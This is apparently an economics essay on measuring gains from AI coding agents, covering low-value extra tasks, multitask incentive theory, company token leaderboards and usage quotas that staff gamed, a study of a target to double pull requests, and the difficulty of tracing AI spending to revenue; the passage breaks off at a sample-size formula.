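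Suppose engineers at the dental software company build ten internal dashboards in a month. Each would have taken 20 hours by hand and takes half an hour with an agent, so the apparent saving is 195 hours. But nobody was willing to spend 20 hours on one, so each must be worth less than 20 hours of work. If each is worth one hour, the company has gained five hours.

Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that Cadillac tasks partly explain why workers feel two to ten times as productive while national productivity grows only modestly. Estimates for office work have the same problem. Anthropic researchers found that people regularly use Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and estimated that it cuts the time those tasks take by 80%, a fivefold speed-up. Under Hulten's theorem, a standard approximation, the productivity gain is the affected share multiplied by the logarithm of the speed-up,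 which gives 0.11 × ln 5, or between 17% and 18%. METR thinks this is probably too high. The 80% applies to the requests people bring to Claude, such as writing a memo from material they already have, and other memos may not speed up as much.

### When the engineer and the company want different things

The inequality concerns the worker's objective, which may differ from the company's profit. For example, an engineer might split a 40-hour week between feature changes, which take four hours each and are worth $2,000 to the company, and refactors, which take two hours each and are worth $50. With AI, a feature change takes 3.5 hours and a refactor takes 15 minutes.

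| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Feature changes | 8 (32 hours) | 9 (31.5 hours) |
| Refactors | 4 (8 hours) | 34 (8.5 hours) |
| All changes | 12 | 43 |
| Value to the company | $16,200 | $19,700 |

The engineer makes 3.6 times as many changes, but their total value rises by only 22%. The engineer spends about as much time on refactors as before but finishes each one in an eighth of the time, so the count rises without anyone gaming it.

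The old workload would take 29 hours with AI instead of 40, an uplift of 38%. The new workload would have taken 104 hours without AI, an uplift of 160%. The company's gain is 22%, below the 38% that looks like the minimum. If customers pay only for features and the refactors bring in nothing, the gain is 12.5%.

The inequality still holds because the engineer wants to work in tidy code as well as raise the company's income. With AI, an hour on features brings in $571 and an hour on refactors brings in $200, so an engineer who cared only about income would do no refactors. If this engineer's objective is (features)^0.8 × (refactors)^0.2, the best use of the week, in whole features, is nine features and 34 refactors. The engineer can then honestly report a 69% gain by that measure, while the company gained 22%.

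The company can close much of this gap by deciding how to use the saved time. If a manager asks for 11 features and six refactors, the same 40 hours bring in $22,300, a gain of 38%. This assumes that colleagues can review the extra features and that customers want them.

The spending can pay off when the count is misleading. Even the 22% gain is worth $3,500 a week, about five times the cost of two tools at Uber's cap. If both kinds of change were worth a tenth as much, the gain would be $350 a week, about half the cost of the tools.

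METR lists further reasons why the three measures can fall in a different order. Workers choose tasks by how much they think AI helps, and the developers in the early-2025 trial misjudged how much it helped them. People may also spend time on a task to learn what an agent can do. How to divide work into tasks is partly a matter of opinion. The proof also assumes that doubling all output doubles its value, but twice as many documents aren't worth twice as much if nobody has time to read them.

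### What developers do with the time

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. Respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it, including interactive dashboards, documentation, tests and experiments that would not have been worth doing by hand. They used Claude in 59% of their work, so roughly 16% of all their work would not have happened without it. In usage data, 8.6% of Claude Code tasks fixed "papercuts", small problems such as badly structured code that staff would normally have put off fixing.

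Estimates by employees of Anthropic, which sells Claude, suggest that they would have done most of their AI-assisted work anyway. They reported spending slightly less time on most kinds of task and producing much more. Anthropic could not tell whether they used the saved time for more engineering, checking Claude's output or something outside work.

In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), 21 developers who use AI reported spending 29% of their week writing code, 17% in meetings, 14% debugging and 10% running tests. If AI halved the time spent writing code, it would free about six hours of a 40-hour week, enough for one or two more feature changes in the example above, or 23 refactors.

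*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) cites evidence that developers with access to GitHub Copilot shifted effort from project management and coordination towards core coding. The theory predicts this shift towards tasks that AI speeds up. The paper also cites a finding that projects using Copilot needed more coordination time to integrate code. A developer's switch to coding may therefore leave colleagues with more of the work that AI has not sped up.

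Developers also throw away some of the extra code. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined two years of logs from the code editors of 800 developers, half of whom used an AI assistant from the software company JetBrains. AI users' typing grew by 587 characters a month, compared with 75 for non-users. Their deletions grew by 102 a month, compared with about eight for non-users. AI users also switched back to the editor from other windows increasingly often, while non-users did so less often over time. Yet half of the 62 developers in a separate survey thought AI had not changed how often they edited their code. The logs end in 2024, before coding agents were common, and the AI users may have differed from the others in ways besides the tool.

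The largest record of agent use comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which classified about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent deploying and running software rose from 14% to 21%, and the share spent writing documents or analysing data roughly doubled to 20%. Anthropic estimated that the value of the average session rose by 27%, based on what a freelancer would charge for the work.

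That estimate is evidence against the idea that agents mostly do trivial work, but it can't rule out Cadillac tasks. A freelancer's price reflects how long a job takes without AI, so a dashboard is priced at the full 20 hours even if nobody would have paid for it. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone used what the sessions produced.

### Whether refactoring and documentation have grown

Refactors and documentation would make up a larger share of agents' work than of people's if agents had mainly added low-value upkeep to codebases. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) took a random sample of 790 commits that Claude Code had helped write, sorted them by type of work, and compared the results with those of an earlier study of 88,704 commits by people.

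| Type of commit | With Claude Code | By people |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 35.7% | 17% |
| Bug fixes | 29.9% | 27% |
| Chores, such as updating dependencies | 7.1% | 31% |
| Documentation | 10.9% | within two points of Claude Code's share |
| Refactors | 9.9% | within two points of Claude Code's share |
| Tests | 5.4% | within two points of Claude Code's share |

Because the total is growing, a steady share still means more refactors and documentation. But in this sample the mix has moved towards features, unlike in the invented engineer's week. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* also found that the added pull requests leaned towards features and bug fixes at the company that ordered its developers to double their output.

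The comparison has weaknesses. Projects that use agents tend to be younger, and young projects need more features. Ordinary automated programs already handle many chores. Each commit gets only one label, so tests committed with a new feature count as part of the feature. The label describes the kind of change, so a feature that no customer wants still counts as a feature.

Other studies do find more refactoring. *Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that agents set out to refactor in 26.1% of their commits to public projects written in the programming language Java. It cites a study of pull requests in which agents refactored 24.9% of the time, compared with 14.9% for people. In the paper's own data, the two most common operations were renaming a variable and changing its type. The refactoring made the code slightly smaller and simpler, but did not consistently reduce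 the number of known design flaws.

GitClear, which sells software for measuring developers' work, reports the opposite trend. Its analysis of 623 million code changes found that moved code had fallen by 70%, according to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026). Developers move code when, for example, they turn repeated lines into one shared function. Changes to code that nobody had touched for a year had fallen by 74% since 2023, and duplicated code had risen by 81%.

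These results can all be true, because an agent can rename hundreds of variables and still write a new function when a similar one already exists. That would raise the number of refactors while the code became more repetitive. The fall in moved code may also be smaller than it looks. An earlier report in GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics* measured moved code as a share of all changed lines, and that share fell from 25% in 2021 to under 10%. If the newer figure is also a share, and developers now change more than three times as many lines, they may be moving as much code as before.

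The evidence on documentation is clearer. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) found that 41.5% of 33,097 pull requests by agents changed some documentation and 9.6% changed nothing else. Some of the most frequently changed files were instructions for the agents. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (2026) found that about 48% of documentation-related pull requests changed only documentation, whether they came from agents or people.

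AI agents often leave existing documentation out of date. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn (2026) found in *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* that 63.2% of 29,669 AI-generated pull requests changed code without updating any documentation. For refactors the figure was 77.5%. Some of those changes, especially refactors, probably needed no update. Even so, these data give little support to the claim that agents overwhelm teams with unnecessary documentation.

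### What maintenance is worth later

The best argument for the engineer's 34 refactors is that $50 is too low a price. Tidier code can prevent failures and speed up later changes. In the example, a refactor that took two hours without AI takes 15 minutes with it, so it is now worth doing if it eventually saves more than 15 minutes of feature work. Refactors that save half an hour are worth doing only with AI, and a codebase may contain hundreds of them. If a colleague spends ten minutes reviewing each one, it has to save more than 25 minutes.

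At $571 an hour, the $50 in the example amounts to about five minutes saved. The main question is therefore whether real refactors save five minutes or an hour, and the evidence is mixed. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study of Windows 7 that found fewer dependencies between parts of the program and fewer defects after release following a dedicated refactoring effort. They also cite research in which fewer than 10% of refactorings removed signs of poor design and more than 30% introduced new ones. Another study they cite found measurable improvement only from large, systematic refactoring. An engineer who has an agent restructure one troublesome part of the code will therefore probably gain more than one who accepts 34 scattered renames.

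Software Improvement Group's *State of Software 2026* (2026) estimates that reducing the accumulated flaws in a system's code can save €870,000 of developer time per system per year, and that strong architecture cuts the time needed to resolve problems by 30%. The firm sells assessments of code quality, and its customers are large organisations with large systems. For the dental software company, €870,000 a year would pay about six or seven employees, which is far more than 100 engineers are likely to waste on messy code in a single product.

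There is better evidence that documentation has a later benefit, though a modest one. In De Michele and Tantithamthavorn's data, code files that agents changed without updating the documentation needed a fix 8.6% to 11.7% more often over the next 30 to 90 days. Agents and developers who update documentation may also be more careful in general, so documentation may account for only part of the difference. Within 90 days, teams had updated the documentation for only 24% of these files, compared with 48% of the files whose documentation agents had updated when they changed the code.

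Maintenance also becomes more valuable as agents write more code. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked code in 182 public projects for about a year after teams merged it. People and agents changed or removed agents' code at about the same overall rate as human code, but agents' code had a 46% higher rate of corrective work, such as bug fixes. Projects needed more corrective work, including from people, in months after agents had written a larger share of the code. Projects that merged more changes without review also needed more corrective work.

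Each fix to an agent's code is another commit, so an activity count rises once when the agent adds a faulty feature and again when someone repairs it. A company that does twice as many refactors and tests may only be keeping up with the code that agents added. That work can be worth doing, because the company would lose customers or time without it, but it won't raise profit above its old level.

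In other kinds of office work, extra output is less likely to be useful later. An additional memo or slide deck rarely makes the next one quicker to write, and it takes up readers' time. Customer support has less room for low-value extra work because customers decide how many questions they ask. If a chatbot answers more of those questions, the team has usually done more of its existing work.

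## What happens when output or AI use becomes a target

The hypothetical engineer who finished 34 refactors in a week did them because they were quick and made the code tidier. If managers rank or pay staff by the number of changes, engineers also have a reason to do refactors they know are useless. Many companies set targets of this kind in 2025 and 2026, some for the number of pull requests and others for how much staff used AI.

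### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns in the economy tend to break down once officials use them for control. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, quotes the wording most people know: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That version comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audits of British universities.

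A measure is useful when it usually tracks something harder to observe. Before coding agents, an engineer who merged many pull requests had usually solved many problems, so a manager could learn something from the count. Rewarding a higher count gives people a reason to raise it in any way they can, including ways that solve no problem. The damage depends on how easy those ways are.

### A worker with two tasks

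Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard economic model of this problem in 1991. A worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only one. Pay consists of a salary plus a bonus that depends on the measured result, which also varies with luck. The worker does some of both tasks without any bonus, but gets tired as total effort rises. In simplified notation, the bonus that serves the employer best, per hour of effort on the measured task, is:

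best bonus = (*b*₁ − *s* × *b*₂) / (1 + *r* × *v* × *k*)

Here *b*₁ and *b*₂ are what another hour is worth to the company on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively, and *s* is how many hours the worker takes away from the unmeasured task for each extra hour on the measured one. Each extra hour that a higher bonus draws to the measured task therefore gains the company *b*₁ and loses it *s* × *b*₂. The denominator, which accounts for luck, grows with the worker's dislike of risk (*r*), the amount of chance in the measure (*v*), and how quickly extra effort becomes a burden (*k*). The bonus should be weaker when the measure is noisy, because the company has to pay people more to accept an uncertain income.

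Suppose an hour on pull requests is worth $100 to the dental software company, and so is an hour spent checking colleagues' code or talking to dentists. If doing more of one doesn't reduce the other, *s* is zero and the best bonus, leaving luck aside, is $100. If each extra hour on pull requests takes 0.8 hours from the other work, the best bonus falls to $20. If that other work is worth $130 an hour instead, the formula gives −$4, so the company should pay no bonus.

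In the extreme case, the worker doesn't care which of the two tasks they do, so even a tiny bonus draws all their effort to the measured one. If the company can't do without the other task, it should pay a fixed salary. Holmström and Milgrom used this to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed salary even though the employer could measure part of the work. They also showed that it can help to give the tasks to different people, with strong bonuses for those whose results are easy to measure and fixed salaries for the rest.

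### When the measured work costs almost nothing

AI changes how much a bonus pays per hour of work. In the earlier example, AI cut a feature change from four hours to 3.5 and a refactor from two hours to 15 minutes. Suppose the company pays $25 for each merged pull request. Without AI, the bonus comes to $6.25 an hour for features and $12.50 for refactors. With AI, it comes to about $7 for features and $100 for refactors.

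An engineer who cared only about the bonus would now do 160 refactors a week, raising the weekly count of pull requests from 12 to 160. At $50 each, the refactors would be worth $8,000 to the company, about half the value of the engineer's weekly work before AI, and the company would also owe $4,000 in bonuses. The company could cut the bonus as pull requests take less time, but no single rate would suit all of them when AI speeds up some eightfold and others hardly at all.

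Counting tokens is worse, because the company pays for every token and a script can use large numbers of them overnight. An hour spent raising a token count can have negative value to the company, so under the formula the worker should be charged for it, even if they neglect nothing else. The argument for rewarding AI use has to be that people would otherwise never learn to use a valuable tool. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that people will of course use a resource more if they hear that doing so will bring them success, but that most people won't try something new without an incentive. The need for an incentive supports a temporary reward at most, since people need to learn a tool only once.

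### Leaderboards and reviews that counted AI use

Some of the loudest encouragement came from companies that gain when others use more AI. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 of tokens (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May that he was excited about "tokenmaxxing startups", according to ABC News.

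At Meta, an employee used company data to build a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, which listed the 250 heaviest users among more than 85,000 staff and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Staff already had a reason to appear keen on AI. In a November 2025 memo, Meta's head of people had told them that the company would reward "exceptional AI-driven impact" and that reviews would treat using AI to deliver results as a core expectation (HR Grapevine, 2025). The memo promised to reward results, but a manager can see token use much more easily than impact.

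Meta's staff used 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user averaged 281 billion, which Munis prices at more than $1.4 million. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely estimates the total cost as $900 million at Anthropic's list prices and perhaps more than $100 million after discounts. Both estimates are rough, because Gergely's $900 million works out to $15 per million tokens, three times the price Munis uses, and agents read most of their input from a cache at a small fraction of the normal price.

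Engineers at Meta told Gergely that many colleagues ran an internal agent that used huge numbers of tokens and produced little. They said that people at the top of the ranking did throwaway work, and one blamed some outages on careless AI-written code. The leaderboard closed two days after The Information reported on it. A notice on the page gave the leak of its data as the reason, while Meta said the employee had decided to close it. One long-serving engineer suspected that Meta had wanted the extra use, because records of engineers working with agents could help train its next coding model. If that guess is right, Meta gained training data as well as the engineers' output.

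In September Meta told engineers that it would not use token counts or AI adoption dashboards to judge their impact. *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that new review guidance dropped "usage of AI" as a criterion. Meta called this a clarification and said it had always judged people on their contributions. But in a July lawsuit, about two dozen employees had alleged that Meta's May layoffs counted low AI use against people who had been away because of illness or a new child (Drecksler, 2026). Meta disputes this.

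Some staff at other companies inflated their usage to avoid looking reluctant to use AI. A software engineer at Microsoft told Gergely that they asked an agent questions the documentation already answered, prototyped features only to throw them away, and used the agent for jobs that were faster by hand. At Salesforce, a widget on engineers' computers showed the minimum they should spend, $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor. Engineers could also look up any colleague's spending, and many aimed for slightly above average.

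Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and began tracking token use on internal leaderboards, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder (2026). Staff created agents to do unnecessary tasks so they could climb a ranking called KiroRank. Amazon said the numbers played no part in performance reviews, but one employee told the Financial Times that managers were looking at them. Another employee told Tech Newsday (*Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*, 2026) that writing scripts to game the ranking was "the most fun I've had at work". They said they started after a reviewer told them they weren't using AI enough.

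Amazon closed KiroRank around the end of May. According to the internal announcement, the ranking had achieved its aim of making people aware of the tools. heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* cites a different account in the Financial Times, in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that the ranking had added to Amazon's costs. Rogelberg (2026), in *AI productivity gains are real but so is bad management*, quotes him as saying, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Fortune (2026) reported that Uber's leaderboard had ranked whole teams by their use of AI tools. Uber had brought in its spending cap by June.

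### What replaced the rankings

Amazon moved to a measure called "normalised deployments", which counts how regularly engineers use AI to write useful code. This measure is harder to inflate than a token total, but it still counts AI use, and somebody has to decide which code is useful.

In October Amazon published a memo to its software engineers in which senior leaders called token use, code changes and similar measures "deeply flawed". They kept the measures anyway, according to Tilo (2026) in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, because the results that matter can take a long time to appear and are hard to isolate. The leaders said the measures had correlated well with those results so far, and they expected this to continue for some time.

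The correlation is weaker support than it sounds, because strong teams may have taken up AI early and would have delivered more anyway. A correlation from a period when few people were gaming the numbers is also a poor guide to a period when careers depend on them. But the memo sensibly advises managers to ask the teams that use AI least why it doesn't help them, and to check whether the heaviest users deliver correspondingly more. It also tells engineers that explaining where AI doesn't help counts in their favour. Using the count to decide whom to talk to gives staff less reason to inflate it than using it to rank them. The memo leaves open whether the measures affect formal reviews or promotions.

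Shopify, which makes software for online shops, worked this way from an early stage. It built a token leaderboard in 2025, and its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, looked into what the top spenders were building. Thawar told Gergely that the company later renamed it a usage dashboard so that people wouldn't compete over it. It also added a cut-off for sudden spikes in spending, which has caught runaway agents. Thawar has found it more useful to see whose tokens cost the most than who uses the most tokens, because the engineers with the most expensive tokens are often doing deep work. This is Shopify's own account of its policy, but an engineer who knows that someone will ask about the bill has less reason to waste money.

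### A quota for AI use

All these accounts depend on a few employees, most of them anonymous, so they can't show how common gaming was. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) could measure it because it drew on the text of every question that staff at a large medical-device company in China put to an internal AI assistant. The company opened the assistant to about 5,000 office, sales and research staff in March 2025, but only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The chief executive's office then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month and fined people about 2% of a month's pay if they repeatedly fell short.

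The quota got more staff to try the tool, with 31.2% using it for the first time in April and another 9.1% in May. It also produced a lot of useless queries. Among people who used the assistant, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% no more than 220. Activity surged towards the end of each month. Gong and colleagues classed 31% of queries as exact repeats or as personal or off-task. The true share of wasted queries may be higher, because they counted sensible but unnecessary questions as work.

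In July 2025 the company cut the quota to 100. Some branches told their staff at once, others told them later, and 15 kept enforcing the old quota of 200 until at least December, so the researchers could compare employees under the two quotas in the same month. The lower quota reduced queries by 29 per person per month, or 30%. Repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop, and useful queries hardly changed. Monthly sales rose by 7% among more than 500 salespeople, the only staff whose individual results the researchers could see.

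The rise in sales is hard to explain by saved time alone. At five minutes each, 29 fewer queries would free less than two and a half hours a month, under 2% of working time. The end-of-month surge may have disrupted selling more than its length suggests, or the branches that switched early may have had better managers, although sales had followed similar trends before the switch. The finding about wasted queries is much firmer, but it applies to a chat assistant. Waste costs more with coding agents, where a pointless session can cost several dollars.

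### A company that told its engineers to double their output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* provides the best test of an output target. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The researchers examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company reached its target in the tenth month. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, the researchers compared each developer with colleagues in the same month and estimated how the gain grew as a developer accumulated AI-written code. Their main estimate is that, at April 2026 levels of use, AI raised the number of pull requests to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have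 been. The number rose about 12% when a developer started using AI, and by a larger amount with further use.

| Comparison | Gain in pull requests |
|---|---|
| April 2026 with early 2025, no adjustment | 2.09 times |
| Main estimate, at April 2026 levels of use | 1.46 times |
| Average over all months since adoption, against colleagues in the same month | 1.22 times |
| The same average, Callaway–Sant'Anna method | 1.18 times, not statistically significant |
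| The same average, Borusyak method | 1.14 times, weakly significant |

The two named methods compare AI users only with developers who had not yet started using AI, which avoids a known bias that arises when effects grow over time. They give lower results partly because they average early months, when people used AI lightly, with later ones. By early 2026 few non-users were left, and their output was rising too. Some of them had actually used AI, since 36 of the 113 developers who appeared never to have adopted it had at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written. These problems make the lowest figures too low.

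The main estimate has the opposite weakness. Productive developers accumulate AI-written code faster, so some of the apparent gain from heavier use may be a result of high output. Output rose about threefold among the heaviest users and not at all among the lightest, which would fit whether AI use raised output or high output raised AI use. The researchers conclude that AI raised the company's output by 1.5 to 2.09 times, depending on how much of a general surge in early 2026 came from better models and AI reviewers that reached everybody at once. Some of that surge could also have come from ways of raising the count that everybody adopted together.

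### Whether the developers gamed the target

The researchers made four checks for a rise that came from the target without more work behind it.

| Check | What gaming would look like | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A jump when the target was announced | A rise of about 10% at that date, with most of the gain coming after each developer started using AI |
| Size | Smaller pull requests | The median grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22% |
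| Type of work | Mostly routine maintenance | Features rose 2.1 times, bug fixes 2.6 times and maintenance 1.9 times, against 1.8 times for all pull requests |
| Hours | Longer working time | Active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain |

Together, these checks make crude gaming unlikely and are evidence that the extra work was not mainly maintenance. The check on hours is the strongest, because each additional pull request adds a timestamp, which makes people appear to have worked longer than they did.

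The timing of the gain is not conclusive evidence that it is real. If AI makes pull requests easier to produce, developers who wanted to inflate their count would do it when they got the tool, and the inflated gain would appear at the same moment as a real one. The researchers reply that non-users faced the same target, but non-users didn't have the tool that made it easier to meet.

Pull request size has a similar problem. The median pull request grew to 1.74 times its old length, but in METR's early-2025 trial AI used about 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing. If that ratio held at this company, each pull request did about as much as before. That would still rule out developers splitting their work into smaller pull requests, but it wouldn't show that the changes became more substantial.

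The researchers sorted pull requests by title and branch name, and a third fitted no category. AI tools write more regular titles, so some of the measured growth in features and fixes comes from clearer labels. A rise in bug fixes is also ambiguous, because the fixes may repair old faults or faults in the new code. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with another feature, which is mildly reassuring.

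### What happened to review

The target counted merged changes but didn't measure how carefully colleagues reviewed them, so review is the unmeasured task in Holmström and Milgrom's sense. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

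The totals point to a shortage of reviewers, although this looks like the neglect that the model predicts. A fifth of pull requests received commented reviews, but there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so the number of commented reviews rose to about 1.7 times its previous level. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and silently approved twice as many. People couldn't keep pace with the number of pull requests, but they didn't give up careful review to raise it.

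The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, and so far there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But teams revert a change only when something goes visibly wrong soon after the merge, so this measure misses faults that surface months later and code that becomes harder to maintain. The merge rate fell gradually from 91% to 85%, which may mean that more proposals were not worth finishing, but it is a poor measure of quality once automatic approval is common.

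### What an extra pull request cost

Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and monthly pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7, from roughly 26 to 44. If AI caused the entire increase, the additional $814 produced 18 more pull requests, at about $45 each.

Under the main estimate, AI accounts for fewer of the pull requests. It implies that developers open 1.46 times as many with AI, so one who opened 44.3 in April would have opened about 30 without it. That leaves 14 extra for $856, or about $60 each. The Borusyak method puts the gain at only 1.21 times nine months after adoption, which would raise the cost to about $110 each. These figures exclude Cursor, which developers also used but the researchers could not price in dollars.

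Each extra pull request costs nearly $100 rather than $60 if a colleague who costs the company $150,000 a year, or about $75 an hour, spends half an hour reviewing it. The company avoided much of that added cost by letting software review and approve changes, but accepted some risk of later faults.

Even at $100 each, the extra pull requests cost far less than pull requests did before. A developer on $150,000 a year who opens 21.2 a month costs about $590 for each one, so the extra ones cover their cost if they are worth about a sixth as much as the old ones. In the dental software example, a feature change worth $2,000 would easily cover its cost, but a refactor worth $50 would not. But Claude Code spending per pull request rose from under $2 to about $19 in nine months. If it keeps rising that fast, each extra change will need to be worth more to cover its cost.

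The study can't show whether the extra changes were worth that much, because it has no data on finished features, customer use or revenue. It also didn't measure design work, meetings or mentoring, so it would miss any effort that engineers moved from these to the counted task. The company had unlimited tool budgets and many new codebases, so the paper describes its results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. In codebases from before 2022, the gain from adopting AI was about 12%, too small to distinguish from chance. An older company that sets the same target could therefore pay more for each extra pull request, or pressure its engineers to produce pull requests that nobody needs.

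## Whether a company can trace AI spending to particular features

An extra pull request that costs $60 is worth the money if it helps win customers, but not if nobody needed it. To judge this, a company would have to trace its AI spending to particular features and find out what those features earned. *Managing AI Token Costs from Direct Model Provider APIs*, a guide from the FinOps Foundation, an industry group for people who manage technology costs, cites a September 2026 survey in which proving value was the most commonly named challenge, chosen by 43% of respondents.

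### Following one bill to one feature

Suppose the dental software company wants to know whether coding agents paid off on its text-message feature. Its 100 engineers each used $250 of tokens in October, $25,000 in total. The finance department has to match those tokens to people and projects, then to pull requests and the tickets that describe the work, then to a release and a feature, and finally to revenue.

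Matching tokens to people and projects mostly depends on setup. A model provider's invoice breaks usage down at most by project, workspace or API key (the code a program uses to identify itself), according to the FinOps Foundation. A company can give each team its own key, or send all requests through a gateway that labels each one with a user and a feature. If a coding tool's vendor handles the requests itself, the company can't add labels and sees only what the vendor reports.

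Matching tokens to code is harder. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* followed 404 engineers for five weeks at JetBrains, whose internal gateway logs every request to a coding agent. The logs show who sent each request and how many tokens it used, but not what it was for, so the researchers could only estimate how much spending went into commits. At least 3% of tokens didn't go into commits, because engineers used them in weeks when their spending was above the median and they committed nothing. The upper estimate is about 39%, based on how little spending fell in weeks with few commits. Some of those tokens were probably still useful, since in 89% of the survey responses about coding agents, technical staff said they had used the agent that week for something besides writing code, such as analysing data or planning.

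Only 35% of the commits named a ticket. If the dental software company's engineers work the same way, and tokens are spread evenly across commits, the finance department could trace between $5,300 and $8,500 of the $25,000 to a ticket. Requiring every change to name its ticket would make much more of the spending traceable, but it would not link the tokens an engineer used while reading unfamiliar code one afternoon to the feature they built the following month.

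Some analytics vendors avoid the problem by dividing the token bill by the number of merged pull requests and calling the result a return on investment. This figure is a cost per unit of output and includes no gain. It also changes for reasons unrelated to efficiency. When a JetBrains engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, commits rose by about 10%, so tokens per commit rose by about 80%. The engineers who spent the most were largely the same people throughout the five weeks, but those with the highest cost per commit kept changing, so a manager who ranked engineers by cost per commit would be ranking them partly by chance. JetBrains sells AI coding tools, so some of this use may have been testing, and commit counts leave out work such as review and design.

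### Shared work and features that would have existed anyway

A refactor can serve several features. Suppose engineers used $300 of tokens on the text-message feature and $900 on tidying the code that finds free appointments, which online booking and reminders also use. If the company splits the $900 three ways, the feature cost $600 in tokens. If it charges the whole refactor to the feature that prompted it, the feature cost $1,200. Both methods are defensible, and better logs would not show which is right. When deciding whether to build the feature, the company should count what it would save by dropping it. That is $300 if engineers would have done the refactor anyway and $1,200 if they did it only for this feature.

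The revenue estimate can be wrong by much more. If the feature brings in $200,000 in its first year, dividing that by $600 gives a return of more than 300 times the spending. This calculation ignores the engineers' pay and credits the agents with sales the company would mostly have made without them. If the engineers would have finished the feature by hand six weeks later, the agents brought forward about six weeks of sales, roughly $23,000.

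Companies build their most promising features first, so those are the ones they would most likely have built without agents. Agents may mainly add lower-ranked projects, like those Macdonald asked about at Uber. A company that traces its token spending to its best-selling feature will therefore tend to overstate how much extra money the agents brought in.

Comparing heavy users with light users has a similar problem, because if the best engineers use agents most, their features will do better regardless of what the agents contributed. The comparison can also understate the agents' effect if stronger engineers use them less. At JetBrains, 178 engineers with no recorded agent use had made a median of 65 commits over the previous seven weeks, compared with 52 for agent users, though the difference could be due to chance.

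Difficult tasks distort the comparison too, because an agent uses more tokens on them and fails more often. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) argues that cost records alone can't show how a different budget would have changed the results, because spending and results come from the same run. Its experiment instead assigned budgets at random to agents repairing 29 small Python programs. A company could assign budgets to its own agents this way, and nobody would have to work without AI.

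### What each method can identify

Every method in the table except the dashboard tries to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

| Method | What the company compares | What it can identify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | Nothing; it counts tokens, users and merged code | Cost and usage | Gives no counterfactual |
| Before and after | The same teams before and after they got the tools | The total change | Includes everything else that changed |
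| Staggered rollout | Teams with the tools and teams still waiting | The effect of access, if both groups were on the same trend | Keen teams often go first, and waiting teams may use AI privately |
| Random access | Teams or tasks chosen by lot | The effect of offering the tools | People may refuse to take part or ignore their assignment |
| Interruption of service | The same people with and without a tool | The short-term effect of losing it | People switch tools or postpone work |
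| Product experiment | Customers with and without a feature | What the feature is worth | Does not show whether agents were needed to build it |

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* relied on developers starting to use AI at different times, as in a staggered rollout. Giving developers access at random provides stronger evidence, but METR had trouble recruiting developers willing to work without AI. Developers who are offered a tool may also not use it. Hua cites a field experiment at one company in which only 44% of the developers offered an AI tool started using it within 29 weeks. If the offer raised average output by 5%, the gain among those who used the tool would be about 5% ÷ 0.44, or 11%, assuming the offer had no effect on those who didn't use it.

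To link its token spending to profit, the dental software company needs two experiments. The first, which randomly assigns access to agents, could show that they raise the number of features from 20 a year to 24. The second, which gives new features to a random half of customers first, could show that the average feature brings in $50,000. Four extra features at $50,000 each would bring in $200,000 a year. That estimate is too high if the extra features came from the bottom of the company's priority list, so the company should test those four separately.

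### How large a test has to be

Many companies are too small to run these experiments with any precision. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of observations needed in each group:

*n* ≈ 16 × σ² / δ²

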